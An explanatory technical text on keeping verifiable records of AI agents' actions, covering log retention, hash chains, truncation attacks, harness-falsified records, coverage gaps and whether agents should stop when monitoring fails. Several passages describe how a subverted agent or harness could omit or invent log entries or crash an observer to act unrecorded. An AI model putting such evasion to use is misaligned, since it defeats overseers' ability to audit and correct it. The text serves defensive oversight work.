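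Six months is a short time for an investigation. It would not have covered the period from Microsoft's crash in April 2021 to its disclosure in July 2023. Sardianos and colleagues also object that intruders can remain undetected, and lawsuits can continue, for longer than six months. They suggest keeping fingerprints of the logs for years after the operator deletes the contents, as the shop does for refused messages. But a fingerprint can only confirm that a surviving copy is genuine.

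### Reasons to delete

An agent's context can include customers' names, addresses and complaints, and most of those customers will have nothing to do with any incident. *Digital & Multimedia Sciences* (2020), a volume from a forensic science conference, includes a presentation that counts the loss of "the privacy of the innocent" among the drawbacks of forensic readiness. Tan mentioned that the other side in a lawsuit could also use an organisation's stored data against it. Tan thought the right retention period could be anything from no time to seven years, depending on the data and the law.

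The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and to stop keeping it in identifiable form once they no longer need it for that purpose. This principle of data minimisation makes it hard to justify storing everything in case it proves useful. It does not rule out security logs, since investigating misuse can be a legitimate purpose. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

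The shop can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and put the fingerprint of the encrypted text in its log. To delete a customer's data, the shop destroys the key. This makes the text unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact, so the log still shows that the agent handled a message and when. Investigators can't recover the text either, so the shop has to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims.

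Companies that supply language models delete data on their own schedules. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted the inputs and outputs of business customers who used its API after 30 days. If the shop had relied on a provider with that policy, the provider would have deleted its record of the order 90 refund before anyone noticed the problem five weeks later. Some customers negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs after responding. These contracts protect confidential data from misuse or theft at the provider, but an investigator then has to rely on the customer's records.

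The customer can still keep its own copy of everything it sends and receives. But some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Under a zero-retention contract, there may be no copy of the original reasoning after the call ends.

### The order to preserve deleted chats

A copyright lawsuit in New York showed that the need for evidence can conflict with promises to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI and wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles for users. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be more likely to delete their chats. If so, the deleted chats would be what statisticians call "missing not at random", and the remaining ones would understate how often ChatGPT had reproduced the articles.

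In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to remove. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users outside the case, since it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. A district judge upheld the order in June. The order did not affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers with zero-retention agreements, for whom OpenAI had no stored data to preserve.

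OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the requirement, and Wang approved the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats had ended on 26 September, except for chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified. But it still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order. People who had deleted a chat that summer therefore could not be sure it was gone, even though almost none of them had any connection to the lawsuit.

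The order was broad because nobody could tell in advance which deleted chats would matter. An operator with good records can be more selective. If the shop suspects a problem with the payments agent's refunds from one week in March, it can suspend deletion of that agent's records from that week, along with the messages and documents the agent read, and keep deleting other customers' data on schedule.

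## How can an investigator tell whether a record is complete?

Suppose an investigator searches the shop's log for an approval of the refund on order 90 and finds none. Perhaps nobody approved the refund. But the shop may also have deleted the entry on schedule, a crash or an intruder may have erased it, or the refund may have taken a route that no software records.

A record has integrity if nobody has changed its contents, and it is complete if nothing is missing from it. Financial auditors test the two separately, as Zhao notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). They check that the recorded transactions happened and that none were left out. The usual tools for protecting a log help mainly with integrity.

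### What a hash chain misses

Each fingerprint in a hash chain depends on its own entry and the fingerprint before it. The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier fingerprint.

| Entry | Contents | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed a refund of 120 dollars on order 81 | a41c |
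| 2 | Allowed a refund of 60 dollars on order 85 | 7be0 |
| 3 | Allowed a refund of 180 dollars on order 90 | 19d3 |

If someone changes entry 2 from 60 dollars to 600, its recomputed fingerprint might be c852, which does not match the stored 7be0. Replacing the stored fingerprint with c852 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, whose fingerprint depended on 7be0. Removing entry 2 also causes a mismatch at entry 3.

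If entry 3 disappears, however, both remaining fingerprints are still correct. The chain looks as if nobody has added a third entry yet, so it passes the check, and the shop has no record of why it paid 180 dollars.

In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik call the deliberate removal of a log's newest entries a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because an intruder will want to delete the entries made just before the break-in. An AI agent that can write to a log of its own actions may also be able to alter it.

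Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 2 and recompute every later fingerprint, since SHA-256 needs no secret key. The chain will still be valid, but the history it records will be false. To detect this, or to detect that entries were deleted from the end, an investigator needs evidence that the intruder could not change.

### Counting entries and storing the count elsewhere

Sequence numbers show how many entries are missing from the middle of a log. If entry 45 comes straight after entry 41, three are missing. Sequence numbers do not show whether entries are missing from the end, because a log that stops at entry 2 looks the same whether or not entry 3 ever existed.

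A closing entry can help show whether a finished log is complete. In an older scheme that Ma and Tsudik analyse, the machine writes this entry last and erases its key, so a log without it is either still open or has lost its end. For open logs, they propose a single signature that covers every entry so far. After each entry, the machine replaces its signing key with a new one that can't be used to work out the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds a signature over all three entries and no key that could sign only the first two. But the intruder can use the current key to sign false entries from then on.

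The shop can also send checkpoints to an outsider, such as its auditor. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's length and latest fingerprint. If the auditor holds a checkpoint for three entries with the latest fingerprint 19d3, and the shop later presents a log with only two entries, the auditor can prove that an entry is missing.

Checking a long hash chain against an old checkpoint means recomputing every fingerprint in between. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a faster method based on a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. For four entries with fingerprints f₁ to f₄, the final value is

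R = H(H(f₁ ‖ f₂) ‖ H(f₃ ‖ f₄))

where H is a function such as SHA-256. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, f₄ and H(f₁ ‖ f₂), and the auditor checks that they produce R. For 80 million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 27 fingerprints. The proof took 3 kilobytes in Crosby and Wallach's prototype, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. A similar proof shows that a new checkpoint extends an old one without changing the past.

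An operator could still show different versions of the log to different auditors, so auditors have to compare their checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach also stress that tampering can be detected only if someone examines the log.

New entries are unprotected until the next checkpoint. Shaw found that up to several hundred Oathpost entries at a time had no checkpoint yet, and a malicious database administrator could have deleted them unnoticed. More frequent checkpoints would reduce this number.

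### Comparing the sender's log with the receiver's

When two machines exchange a message, each can record it, and an investigator can compare the records to find gaps in either. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a protocol based on this idea for computers that do not trust each other.

Suppose the customer-service agent's machine sends a refund request to the payments agent's machine. The sender adds the request to its own hash chain, then attaches a signed statement of the new entry's number and fingerprint. The receiver checks the signature, records the message in its own chain, and replies with a signed statement of its own. Each machine now has proof of what the other's log should contain.

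Because a fingerprint depends on everything before it, signing one commits a machine to its whole log up to that point. If the sender later deletes the request, its remaining entries cannot reproduce the fingerprint it signed. A dishonest machine might keep a separate log for each partner. To prevent this, its partners forward its signed statements to witnesses, which are other machines assigned to check it. The witnesses require it to send all the entries between the earliest and latest statements, and check that those entries form a single chain.

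PeerReview cannot expose a message between two compromised machines if both omit it from their logs and it doesn't affect what they send to other machines. If a machine fails to acknowledge a message, the others can only suspect it, because the network may be slow. Witnesses also replay a machine's inputs through a trusted copy of its software, which must always give the same output for the same input. Language models often give different outputs for the same input, so agent operators could adopt PeerReview's signed statements more easily than its replays.

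The protocol would also leave the order 82 message out of the log, because a receiver discards any message with an invalid signature and logs only those that pass. The shop can check for missing messages by comparing the number sent with the number accepted or refused. If the customer-service agent's machine recorded 1,000 messages sent on its own connection, and the payments gateway recorded 985 accepted and 9 refused, then 6 are unaccounted for.

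Many agent systems have only one log. The software that runs the language model and carries out its tool calls, often called a harness, also writes that log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework's own software.

In an experiment, one harness was given a hash chain and made to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness computed the chain's hashes from records that were already false. A separate program had logged the traffic between the harness and the model, and comparing that log with the harness's records revealed the false records in all 28 runs.

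When an investigator compares the harness's record with an outside log, anything that appears only in the log was omitted from the record, and anything that appears only in the record was invented or altered. In a later test, Dai and colleagues fixed their rules before collecting the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. People reading records without an outside log did much worse. In a separate set, where half the records had one careful alteration, the majority of a three-person panel noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered records.

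The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with one OpenAI model, yet the records of those runs looked complete.

A log of model traffic won't expose false information that the harness also gives to the model, because the same falsehood enters both logs. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness report failed software tests as passed. They caught all 11 cases because they had also logged the test program's result code. They used only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer and more complicated work might cause more false alarms.

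### Can a crash erase a decision the agent has already acted on?

Log entries can be lost without an attack. Under some settings, a database reports that it has saved an entry while the entry is still in memory, because writing to disk takes longer. If the database then crashes, it loses its newest entries, and the remaining hash chain still passes verification.

Shaw tested whether Oathpost's policy decision point avoids this. The decision point saves each decision to disk, in a separate hash chain for each customer, before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it replies that the service is unavailable. A test program sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, gave each a unique identifier, and kept its own list of the answers. After each run, Shaw compared this list with the chain.

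Shaw did five runs for each of 13 types of fault and five runs without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. In most runs, a fault began after 20 seconds and lasted 20 seconds. The faults included stopping, crashing, freezing and slowing down the database, cutting the network connection to it, and filling its storage. Shaw also killed the decision point itself, and crashed or froze the policy engine and the cache that holds call counters.

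| What the test program received | Requests | Requests with a decision in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 | 125,112 |
| A reply that the service was unavailable | 29,166 | 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 |

Every decision that reached the test program was in the chain exactly once, no entry lacked a matching request, and all 70 chains verified.

A result of zero missing decisions could also mean that the comparison could not detect a loss. Shaw therefore repeated the database crash five times with the weaker setting, under which the database reports a save before the data is on disk. Seven decisions that the test program had already received vanished, at least one in each run, yet every chain still passed verification. Under the normal setting, none vanished in five crashes. If the setting made no difference, the five runs with losses would all fall under the weaker setting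 by chance about once in 252 times.

Each fault was tested in only five runs. Even if the runs are independent, five without a loss cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the fault causes a loss in up to 45% of runs. All the software ran on one laptop, and Shaw built both Oathpost and the program that checked it. The tests covered only accidental kinds of fault, one at a time, and included no power failures or dishonest operators. The weakened setting tested only the check for missing decisions, not the checks for duplicates or invented entries.

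The chain does not record the other 29,165 requests that received an "unavailable" reply. This does not break Oathpost's guarantee, which covers only decisions. But the chain would not show that someone had probed the system during an outage, so the shop also needs a log of attempts at the enforcement point.

### Why "recorded" does not mean "ran"

The table's last row includes 287 requests that received no answer even though the decision point had recorded a decision. In some cases, the decision point saved an entry and then crashed before it could reply. Only one recorded request received an "unavailable" reply. The database had saved the decision but crashed before confirming it, so the decision point treated the save as failed.

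Late answers were much more common. Oathpost's client software waits two seconds for a decision, and 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those delivered, took longer. The test program received them because it waited up to ten seconds. The real client would have given up and, depending on its settings, either refused the call or let it run without a decision. All the late and unanswered cases with recorded decisions came from runs with a fault.

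An entry allowing a refund proves that the decision point allowed it, but not that the tool ran or that the customer got the money. Shaw suggests, but has not tested, that the client could send its deadline with each request so that the decision point can refuse instead of recording a decision too late.

Saving every decision before answering limits how many decisions a customer's agents can get each second. Each entry needs the fingerprint of the previous one, so Oathpost writes a customer's entries one at a time. Over five repetitions, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. The weaker database setting, which risks losing entries, was barely faster, with a median of 59.6.

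This is enough for many organisations. A company with 1,000 agents that each make 200 tool calls a day needs about 2.3 decisions a second on average. If each agent made 10,000 calls a day, the company would need about 116 and would have to divide its agents among several chains. A distant database would lower the limit. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database, the rate fell to about one decision a second.

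### When can records support a claim?

A log can pass every check and still not settle the question that an investigator, a customer or a regulator is asking. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

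A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. The checkable version of this claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. A signed-in person must have approved each email before it was sent, for that recipient and that exact attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

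Suppose an auditor is checking a claim that every email of a certain kind followed a policy. The records support the claim if they cover all of those emails and each one followed the policy. They contradict it if even one email broke the policy. If some emails are missing from the records and the rest followed the policy, the auditor can't decide the claim and says which record is missing.

| What the auditor finds about one email | Verdict on that email |
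|---|---|
| All three logs agree, and the server recorded an approval before the email went out | It followed the policy |
| The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval | It broke the policy, which contradicts the claim for all of March |
| The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour no longer exists | Undecidable, because an approval may have existed |
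| The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's signed and verified log has no entry for it | Undecidable, because someone else may have used the account |

Zhao proves that supporting such a claim is harder than contradicting it. Let R(w) be the records that an auditor would receive if w were the true history of the month. Suppose that two possible histories leave the same records,

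R(w₁) = R(w₂)

but the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. A rule that reads only the records must give the same verdict for both. Unless that verdict is "undecidable", it will be wrong for one of them.

Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log would be the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the record is complete. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the log don't help, because an email that was never logged doesn't affect them.

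The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's side records them, the same records could exist even if no person had approved anything. An independent record of an approval that leaves out the recipient cannot show that the person approved sending the file to that address.

A claim is therefore supported only if independent evidence rules out an unrecorded violation. The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may leave out actions but never invent them, and that independent parties keep accurate records. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can also invent entries. Allowing for invented entries would not make claims easier to support, since it only adds possible histories. It would weaken a contradiction that relied on an entry in the agent's own log, since that entry could be false. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits.

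According to Shaw, the latest revision of Sharif's proposed log format adds signed statements that a log is complete. Such a statement identifies who is responsible if the log turns out to have gaps. If it comes from the operator, though, an investigator still needs independent evidence that the log is complete.

### Actions that never reach the recorder

Shaw assumed in the experiment that every tool call went through the decision point. If a refund reaches the bank by another route, the log has no entry for it, and no gap in the numbering or broken fingerprint to show that one is missing. An agent's coverage is the share of its actions that pass through the checking and recording software.

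*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measures coverage by running a fixed set of 15 test actions through real agent software and comparing each control's record of its decisions with what the operating system observed. In one configuration, checks inside the agent's software and at a gateway covered all the tool calls in the test. However, eight of the 15 actions were not tool calls of this kind, and they took effect without any check.

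A control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed, so a second control nearby may add detail without covering more actions. Monitoring in the operating system can reach more kinds of action but records less about each one. It might show that a program opened a file, but not which tool call caused it. Toyoda and colleagues tested only one product of this type, and it checked 7 of the 15 actions. They recommend combining controls at different layers. They tested only some of the routes they identified and based their conclusions about the others on analysis.

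The shop can also check its log against the effects of its agents' actions. Every refund appears in the bank's records, whichever route the request took. Suppose the bank lists 1,204 refunds for March, the shop's log lists 1,206 approvals, and 1,203 of them match by order, amount and recipient. The three approvals without a refund may be decisions made late in the month or failed payments. The one refund without an approval needs investigating, because either nobody approved it or the approval is missing from the log. The shop has to match individual refunds, since an unapproved refund and an unpaid approval would cancel out in the totals.

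Some actions leave nothing for an outside party to record. If a subverted agent reads a customer's file and does nothing else, neither the bank nor the mail gateway will have any trace of it. To detect this, the shop needs the database to log every read somewhere the agent cannot write.

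## Should an agent be stopped when its actions cannot be checked or recorded?

Suppose the disk that holds the shop's log fills up at two in the morning, while the payments agent is processing a queue of refunds. The policy decision point can still evaluate each refund but cannot save its decision. If the agent continues, it may pay refunds that nobody can later explain, but if it stops, customers wait until an engineer frees some space.

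NIST, the US standards institute, lets each organisation decide whether to shut down a system when its audit logging fails. Its control AU-5 requires the organisation to alert chosen staff within a set time and to take further actions that it has decided on in advance. NIST's examples of these actions include overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system, and no longer producing records. An optional addition to the control requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless the system has another way to log. NIST does not include this addition in any of its standard sets of controls, even the one for high-impact systems.

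### The case for refusing

The argument for failing closed is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, sets rules for agents that release payments or delete database tables. Any uncertainty, such as a lost connection to the policy decision point or an answer the software does not recognise, must lead to a refusal. Schrock writes that "the safe default is to withhold, not to allow." The refusal must also take effect before anything changes, so the enforcement point must sit in front of the payment system. A check that ran alongside it could only report a bad payment afterwards.

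PayPal follows this rule for access to language models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which more than 12,000 PayPal developers reach models from several companies. The gateway rejects a request if the service that checks permissions is down, and withholds a request if a required check for personal or payment data cannot finish. Sasidharan and colleagues argue that an access rule doesn't really count as a rule if it silently lapses during an outage.

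Failing open also makes an attacker's job easier, because they can make the check unavailable instead of deceiving it. In Shaw's product Oathpost, each worker process of the decision point handles at most 64 requests at once and rejects any more. Shaw notes that the caller cannot distinguish such a rejection from an outage. An attacker who controlled one agent could therefore flood the service with requests until other agents that fail open made their calls unchecked.

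Refusing unauthorised actions doesn't have to slow an agent down. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compared several versions of the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. In 100 trials with invalid or outdated permission, the fail-open version carried out every action, and the simplest fail-closed version carried out none. On Linux, both completed about 319 actions a second in normal operation. However, the trials tested bad permissions, not an unavailable permission service, so they provide little evidence about the harm of refusing legitimate requests during an outage.

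### The case for continuing

Recording software can also cause failures. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records agents' actions in a form that outsiders can check. Under its design rules, recording must never stall the agent or make it fail. The agent's machine only adds short records to a local file, and other machines do the slow work, such as signing. If those machines are unreachable or the local file is full, the software drops or summarises events under a stated policy.

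NovaFabric's load test shows why a designer might want this rule. With 314 machines sending records, the service that received them lost nothing, but it could handle no more than 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. Agents that had to wait for an answer before each action would have spent much of their time idle. The drawback of not waiting is that a record may be incomplete when someone needs it, so Seyedkazemi Ardebili also reports how much of the expected evidence each record contains. The average over ten test scenarios was 65%, mainly because NovaFabric does not yet capture some types of events.

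Which records a system drops also matters. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for evaluating policies, holds its decision records in memory and uploads them periodically. Shaw points out that it drops the oldest records when this memory is full. In a long outage, the shop would lose the records of the first decisions, which might show how an attack began.

PayPal's gateway blocks requests when it cannot check access, but keeps serving them when measurement fails. Sasidharan and colleagues write that "a telemetry outage must never become a traffic outage", where telemetry is the data a system reports about its own operation. An early version of the gateway queued records of model use in memory and silently lost some when the queue was full, when repeated attempts to send them failed, when a server shut down, or when a user disconnected early. These records did not include access decisions,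 but a queue of access decisions could fail in the same ways.

PayPal fixed this without making users wait for the log. The proxy that carries the traffic now writes an entry for every request, including interrupted and rejected ones, even when the permission service is down. A proxy crash can still lose a few seconds of entries. During the change, PayPal ran the old and new systems side by side to compare their records. An operator that lets agents continue can therefore still choose a recorder that loses seconds of data instead of an unknown amount.

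### Why do the proposed internet standards disagree?

Shaw reviews several drafts on agent records that individuals have submitted to the IETF. Sharif's proposed log format requires a record before any high-risk action. Before the system releases a permission, a draft by Gruszka requires it to save a record that the agent has used the human approval, so that the agent can't use the same approval again after a crash. By contrast, a draft by Liu and Ni recommends that hooks that only observe an agent generally fail open, which means the agent can continue if the hook fails.

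Part of the disagreement arises because the two rules cover different components. Gruszka's rule applies to software that grants permission, while Liu and Ni's applies to software that could never block anything. If the shop has a working policy check and loses one of several observers, stopping the agent adds little protection.

The positions do conflict when an observer supplies the only record of a high-risk action. Liu and Ni's advice would let the action run, and Sharif's would not. If a subverted agent can easily crash the observer, for example by writing one strange message, the fail-open rule lets the agent choose which of its actions go unrecorded.

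### Continuing with a gap marker

A gap marker lets an agent continue during an outage and gives reviewers a list of actions to examine afterwards.

Tracekit, another recorder that Shaw describes, has a separate setting for each class of tool. If the service that signs its records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks tools in the closed class. Tools in the open class continue to run, and the service later writes a signed record of the gap. The shop could put refunds in the closed class and order lookups in the open one. Oathpost instead has one setting for each role, the identity under which an agent acts. It would therefore block a payments agent with a single fail-closed role from looking up orders whenever it blocked refunds.

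If the shop stored its markers on the same full disk as its log, an action could run without leaving any record. The enforcement point should save the marker before the call runs, on separate storage that the agent cannot write to, and refuse the call if it cannot save the marker either. Matching refunds against the bank's records would also reveal any unchecked refund that has no marker.

Sometimes only part of a check fails. Oathpost keeps its counts of recent calls in a separate cache. If the cache is down, the decision point refuses requests from strictly enforced roles, but for other roles it treats the counts as zero and records that it did not evaluate the rules that depend on them. If forty refunds then go through in an hour, a reviewer can see that the refund limit was not checked.

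### What does a durable record cost?

Waiting until each record is safely on disk takes time. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured this delay in a prototype that gives the caller a signed receipt for each policy decision, stating whether the record had reached the disk. The test used four threads making requests on one computer.

| When the prototype answers | Decisions per second | Median delay |
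|---|---|---|
| After checking the policy, with no record | 1.7 million | Under 0.001 milliseconds |
| After writing a signed record that may still be in memory | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| After saving the signed record to disk | About 242 | 16 milliseconds |

Adding threads did not increase the prototype's speed because, like Oathpost, it writes records one at a time. With eight threads it still saved about 243 records a second, and the median delay doubled to 32 milliseconds. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests. Beshane chose this because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering that the software would later have to hide or reject.

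A delay of 16 milliseconds makes little difference to an agent whose language model takes seconds to respond. The limit on decisions per second matters more to a busy operator. A single workload at PayPal has reached 60,000 requests a minute, or 1,000 a second, so PayPal would have to divide its records among several chains. Beshane's figures come from one computer and leave out network delays.

Xu's comparison separates the cost of checking from the cost of recording.

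| Version of the software | Actions per second on Linux | Actions per second on Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open, nothing saved to disk | 319 | 20.6 |
| Fail-closed, nothing saved to disk | 319 | 21.5 |
| Fail-closed, with permissions and an ordinary log saved to disk | 163 | 11.7 |
| Fail-closed, with a record before and after each action, crash recovery and sealed evidence | 42 | 3.0 |

The Windows and Linux machines had different hardware, so figures can be compared only within a column. In both columns, the full version ran at about one-seventh of the fail-open speed, and almost all of the slowdown came from the steps after the permission check. An operator could therefore block any action whose permission cannot be checked, and use the slowest form of recording only for actions that could do serious harm.

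The full version also does not mark an action as finished until it has saved the evidence. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. But this software saves the evidence after it sends the action to its target. If the shop used the same order, a refund could go out before the write failed, and leaving it marked as unfinished would not bring the money back. To prevent unrecorded refunds, the shop has to save a record of the decision before paying and record the result afterward.

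### Moving to the safest available state

The safe response to a failure depends on the machine. A railway signal that loses its connection turns red, because a stopped train is safer than a moving one. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it has backup systems that keep it flying.

The safest state also differs between agents. If the shop's log fails, the payments agent may be safest if it keeps looking up orders, finishes any refund already started, and puts new ones in a queue. An agent that blocks payments from stolen cards is closer to the aircraft, since stopping it would let those payments through. NIST's optional shutdown rule allows for such cases by accepting a reduced mode of operation instead of a full stop.

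Designing a safe state takes more work than choosing whether to fail open or fail closed. Someone has to decide in advance what each agent may do without its normal checks. They also have to test that the software enters the safe state, because an untested one could fail during the outage it was meant for.

### Two outages caused by unexpected data

In 2025 Google and Cloudflare both had large outages because software that checks requests could not handle data from inside the company.

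Google's incident report describes a program called Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's cloud services complies with policies such as usage limits. In May, Google added a new kind of check, with a fault that would crash the program if it read a policy with blank fields. No policy used the check yet, so the fault did not appear during the gradual release. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

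Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the new check about 40 minutes after the outage began. The largest region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database. Google's public status page was also down, so Google posted its first notice about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Google promised to separate the checks from each other and make them fail open, so that one broken check would no longer block requests.

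Cloudflare, whose network protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, reported that a change to database permissions on 18 November made a query return duplicate rows. This doubled the size of a file that its software used to identify bots. The software normally used about 60 entries and had a limit of 200, which the new file exceeded. The software crashed, and visitors to many websites got error pages for about three hours. The faulty file appeared only intermittently at first, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

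Some customers still used an older version of the software, which did not crash. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked visitors with low scores could turn away real people. Continuing after a failed check can therefore cause harm if the software fills in a misleading result. "Not evaluated" would have been a better value than zero. Cloudflare also found that its debugging tools slowed its responses because they used so much processing power to collect details of the crashes.

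In both cases, software that should have rejected one bad piece of data rejected its users' requests instead. It could have refused the new file, kept a copy for the engineers, and continued with the last valid version. After another outage that December, Cloudflare said it would change its software to log such errors and then use a known-good configuration or let traffic through without a score. PayPal's gateway already keeps the last good version of a policy in force if an update fails to load, as Sasidharan and colleagues describe.

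Old rules can also be dangerous, because an attacker who could make every policy update fail would keep a stolen key working even after the shop revoked it. The shop should limit how long an old version may stay in use, and send urgent changes, such as key revocations and kill switches, by a separate route.

These outages are a good argument against letting one faulty check stop everything, but weaker evidence that a check on who may move money should fail open. A usage limit or a bot score mostly guards against excess traffic, and losing it for a few hours does much less harm than leaving payments unchecked for the same time.

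### A shutdown that exposed an intrusion

In August 2017 a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down because its safety system detected a fault in itself. The plant used Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, which stop the process if conditions become dangerous. Each controller runs the same program on several processors and compares them. Some detected a mismatch and entered their safe state, halting the plant.

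The owner called in investigators, who found that intruders had reached a computer used to program the controllers and had installed malicious software, later named Triton. The security company FireEye, which published an analysis that December, thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. The controllers stopped because two copies of a program that should have matched did not. They could not recognise an attack, but the shutdown gave the owner a reason to investigate.

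Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said in a 2019 talk that a controller had also halted part of the plant earlier, in June. The manufacturer's engineers collected logs and diagnostic data but treated the problem as a mechanical fault. Nobody recognised the data as evidence of an intrusion, and the intruders had two more months in the network.

The Triton case supports stopping when a safety system cannot confirm that it is working correctly, especially where continuing could kill people. It also shows that a stop exposes an intruder only if someone then considers that an attack may have caused it. If the shop's staff restart a crashed monitor every morning without asking why it crashed, failing closed will cost them refunds, and they won't learn what caused the crashes.

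### When does refusing cost less than continuing?

A simple rule compares the expected harm of an unchecked action with the cost of refusing it. Let p be the chance that the action does harm, H the size of the harm, and C the cost of refusing. The shop should refuse if

p × H > C

Suppose the payments agent can also change the bank account to which the shop pays a supplier. Delaying a genuine change costs 2 dollars in staff time, and a fraudulent change costs 50,000 dollars. All figures here are invented. If 1 request in 100,000 is fraudulent, the expected harm per request is 50 cents, and the shop should let the agent continue. If 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent, the expected harm is 50 dollars, and the shop should stop the agent. The two costs are equal when the probability of fraud, p, is 2/50,000, or 1 in 25,000.

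The shop might know from past records that 1 request in 100,000 is fraudulent, but this is the wrong figure to use during an outage. It needs the chance of fraud given that the monitor is down, and an attacker may have brought the monitor down or waited for it to fail. Suppose the monitor is down for 0.1% of honest requests and 20% of fraudulent ones. Bayes' rule gives

P(fraud | monitor down) = (0.2 × 0.00001) / (0.2 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.002

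or about 1 in 500. The expected harm is now 100 dollars, so the shop should refuse, even though it would have been right to continue if outages had nothing to do with fraud.

If the monitor were down for 5% of honest requests, the chance of fraud during an outage would be only about 1 in 25,000, and refusing the request would be about as good as allowing it. An unreliable monitor fails so often for ordinary reasons that a failure is weak evidence of an attack. Making the monitor more reliable reduces refusals and makes each outage stronger evidence of an attack.

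The 20% figure is the hardest to estimate, partly because it depends on the shop's own policy. If attackers know that the agent continues when the monitor is down, they have a reason to disable the monitor, and the figure rises. If they know that the agent stops, disabling the monitor gets them no money. They might still do it to disrupt the shop, which is a drawback of failing closed. Under that policy, a single malformed message that crashes the checker could stop every agent that depends on it.

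The rule gives different answers for different actions.

| Action | Cost of refusing | Possible harm | Refuse if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.50 dollars | 20 dollars | 1 in 40 |
| Pay a refund | 2 dollars | 200 dollars | 1 in 100 |
| Change a supplier's bank account | 2 dollars | 50,000 dollars | 1 in 25,000 |
| Block a card payment that looks stolen | 300 dollars | 100 dollars | Never |

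If the chance of harm during an outage were 1 in 500 for every action, the shop would refuse only the change of bank account. For the action in the last row, refusing costs more than the harm would, even if the harm were certain. A single setting for the whole payments agent would be wrong for at least one of these actions. This is the main argument for having a separate setting for each class of tool, as in Tracekit.

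The calculation so far assumes that refusing prevents all of the harm. If a working monitor would catch only 60% of fraudulent changes, refusing saves 60% as much, and the threshold moves from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 15,000. A failed log matters less than a failed check, because the check can still block bad requests. Without a record, though, the shop may be less able to recover its losses or prevent them from happening again. If this adds 5,000 dollars to the average loss, the shop should stop only if the chance of harm is above 1 in 2,500. This assumes that the log's failure is unrelated to an attack, but an intruder who wanted to hide an action that the check allows would attack the log first.

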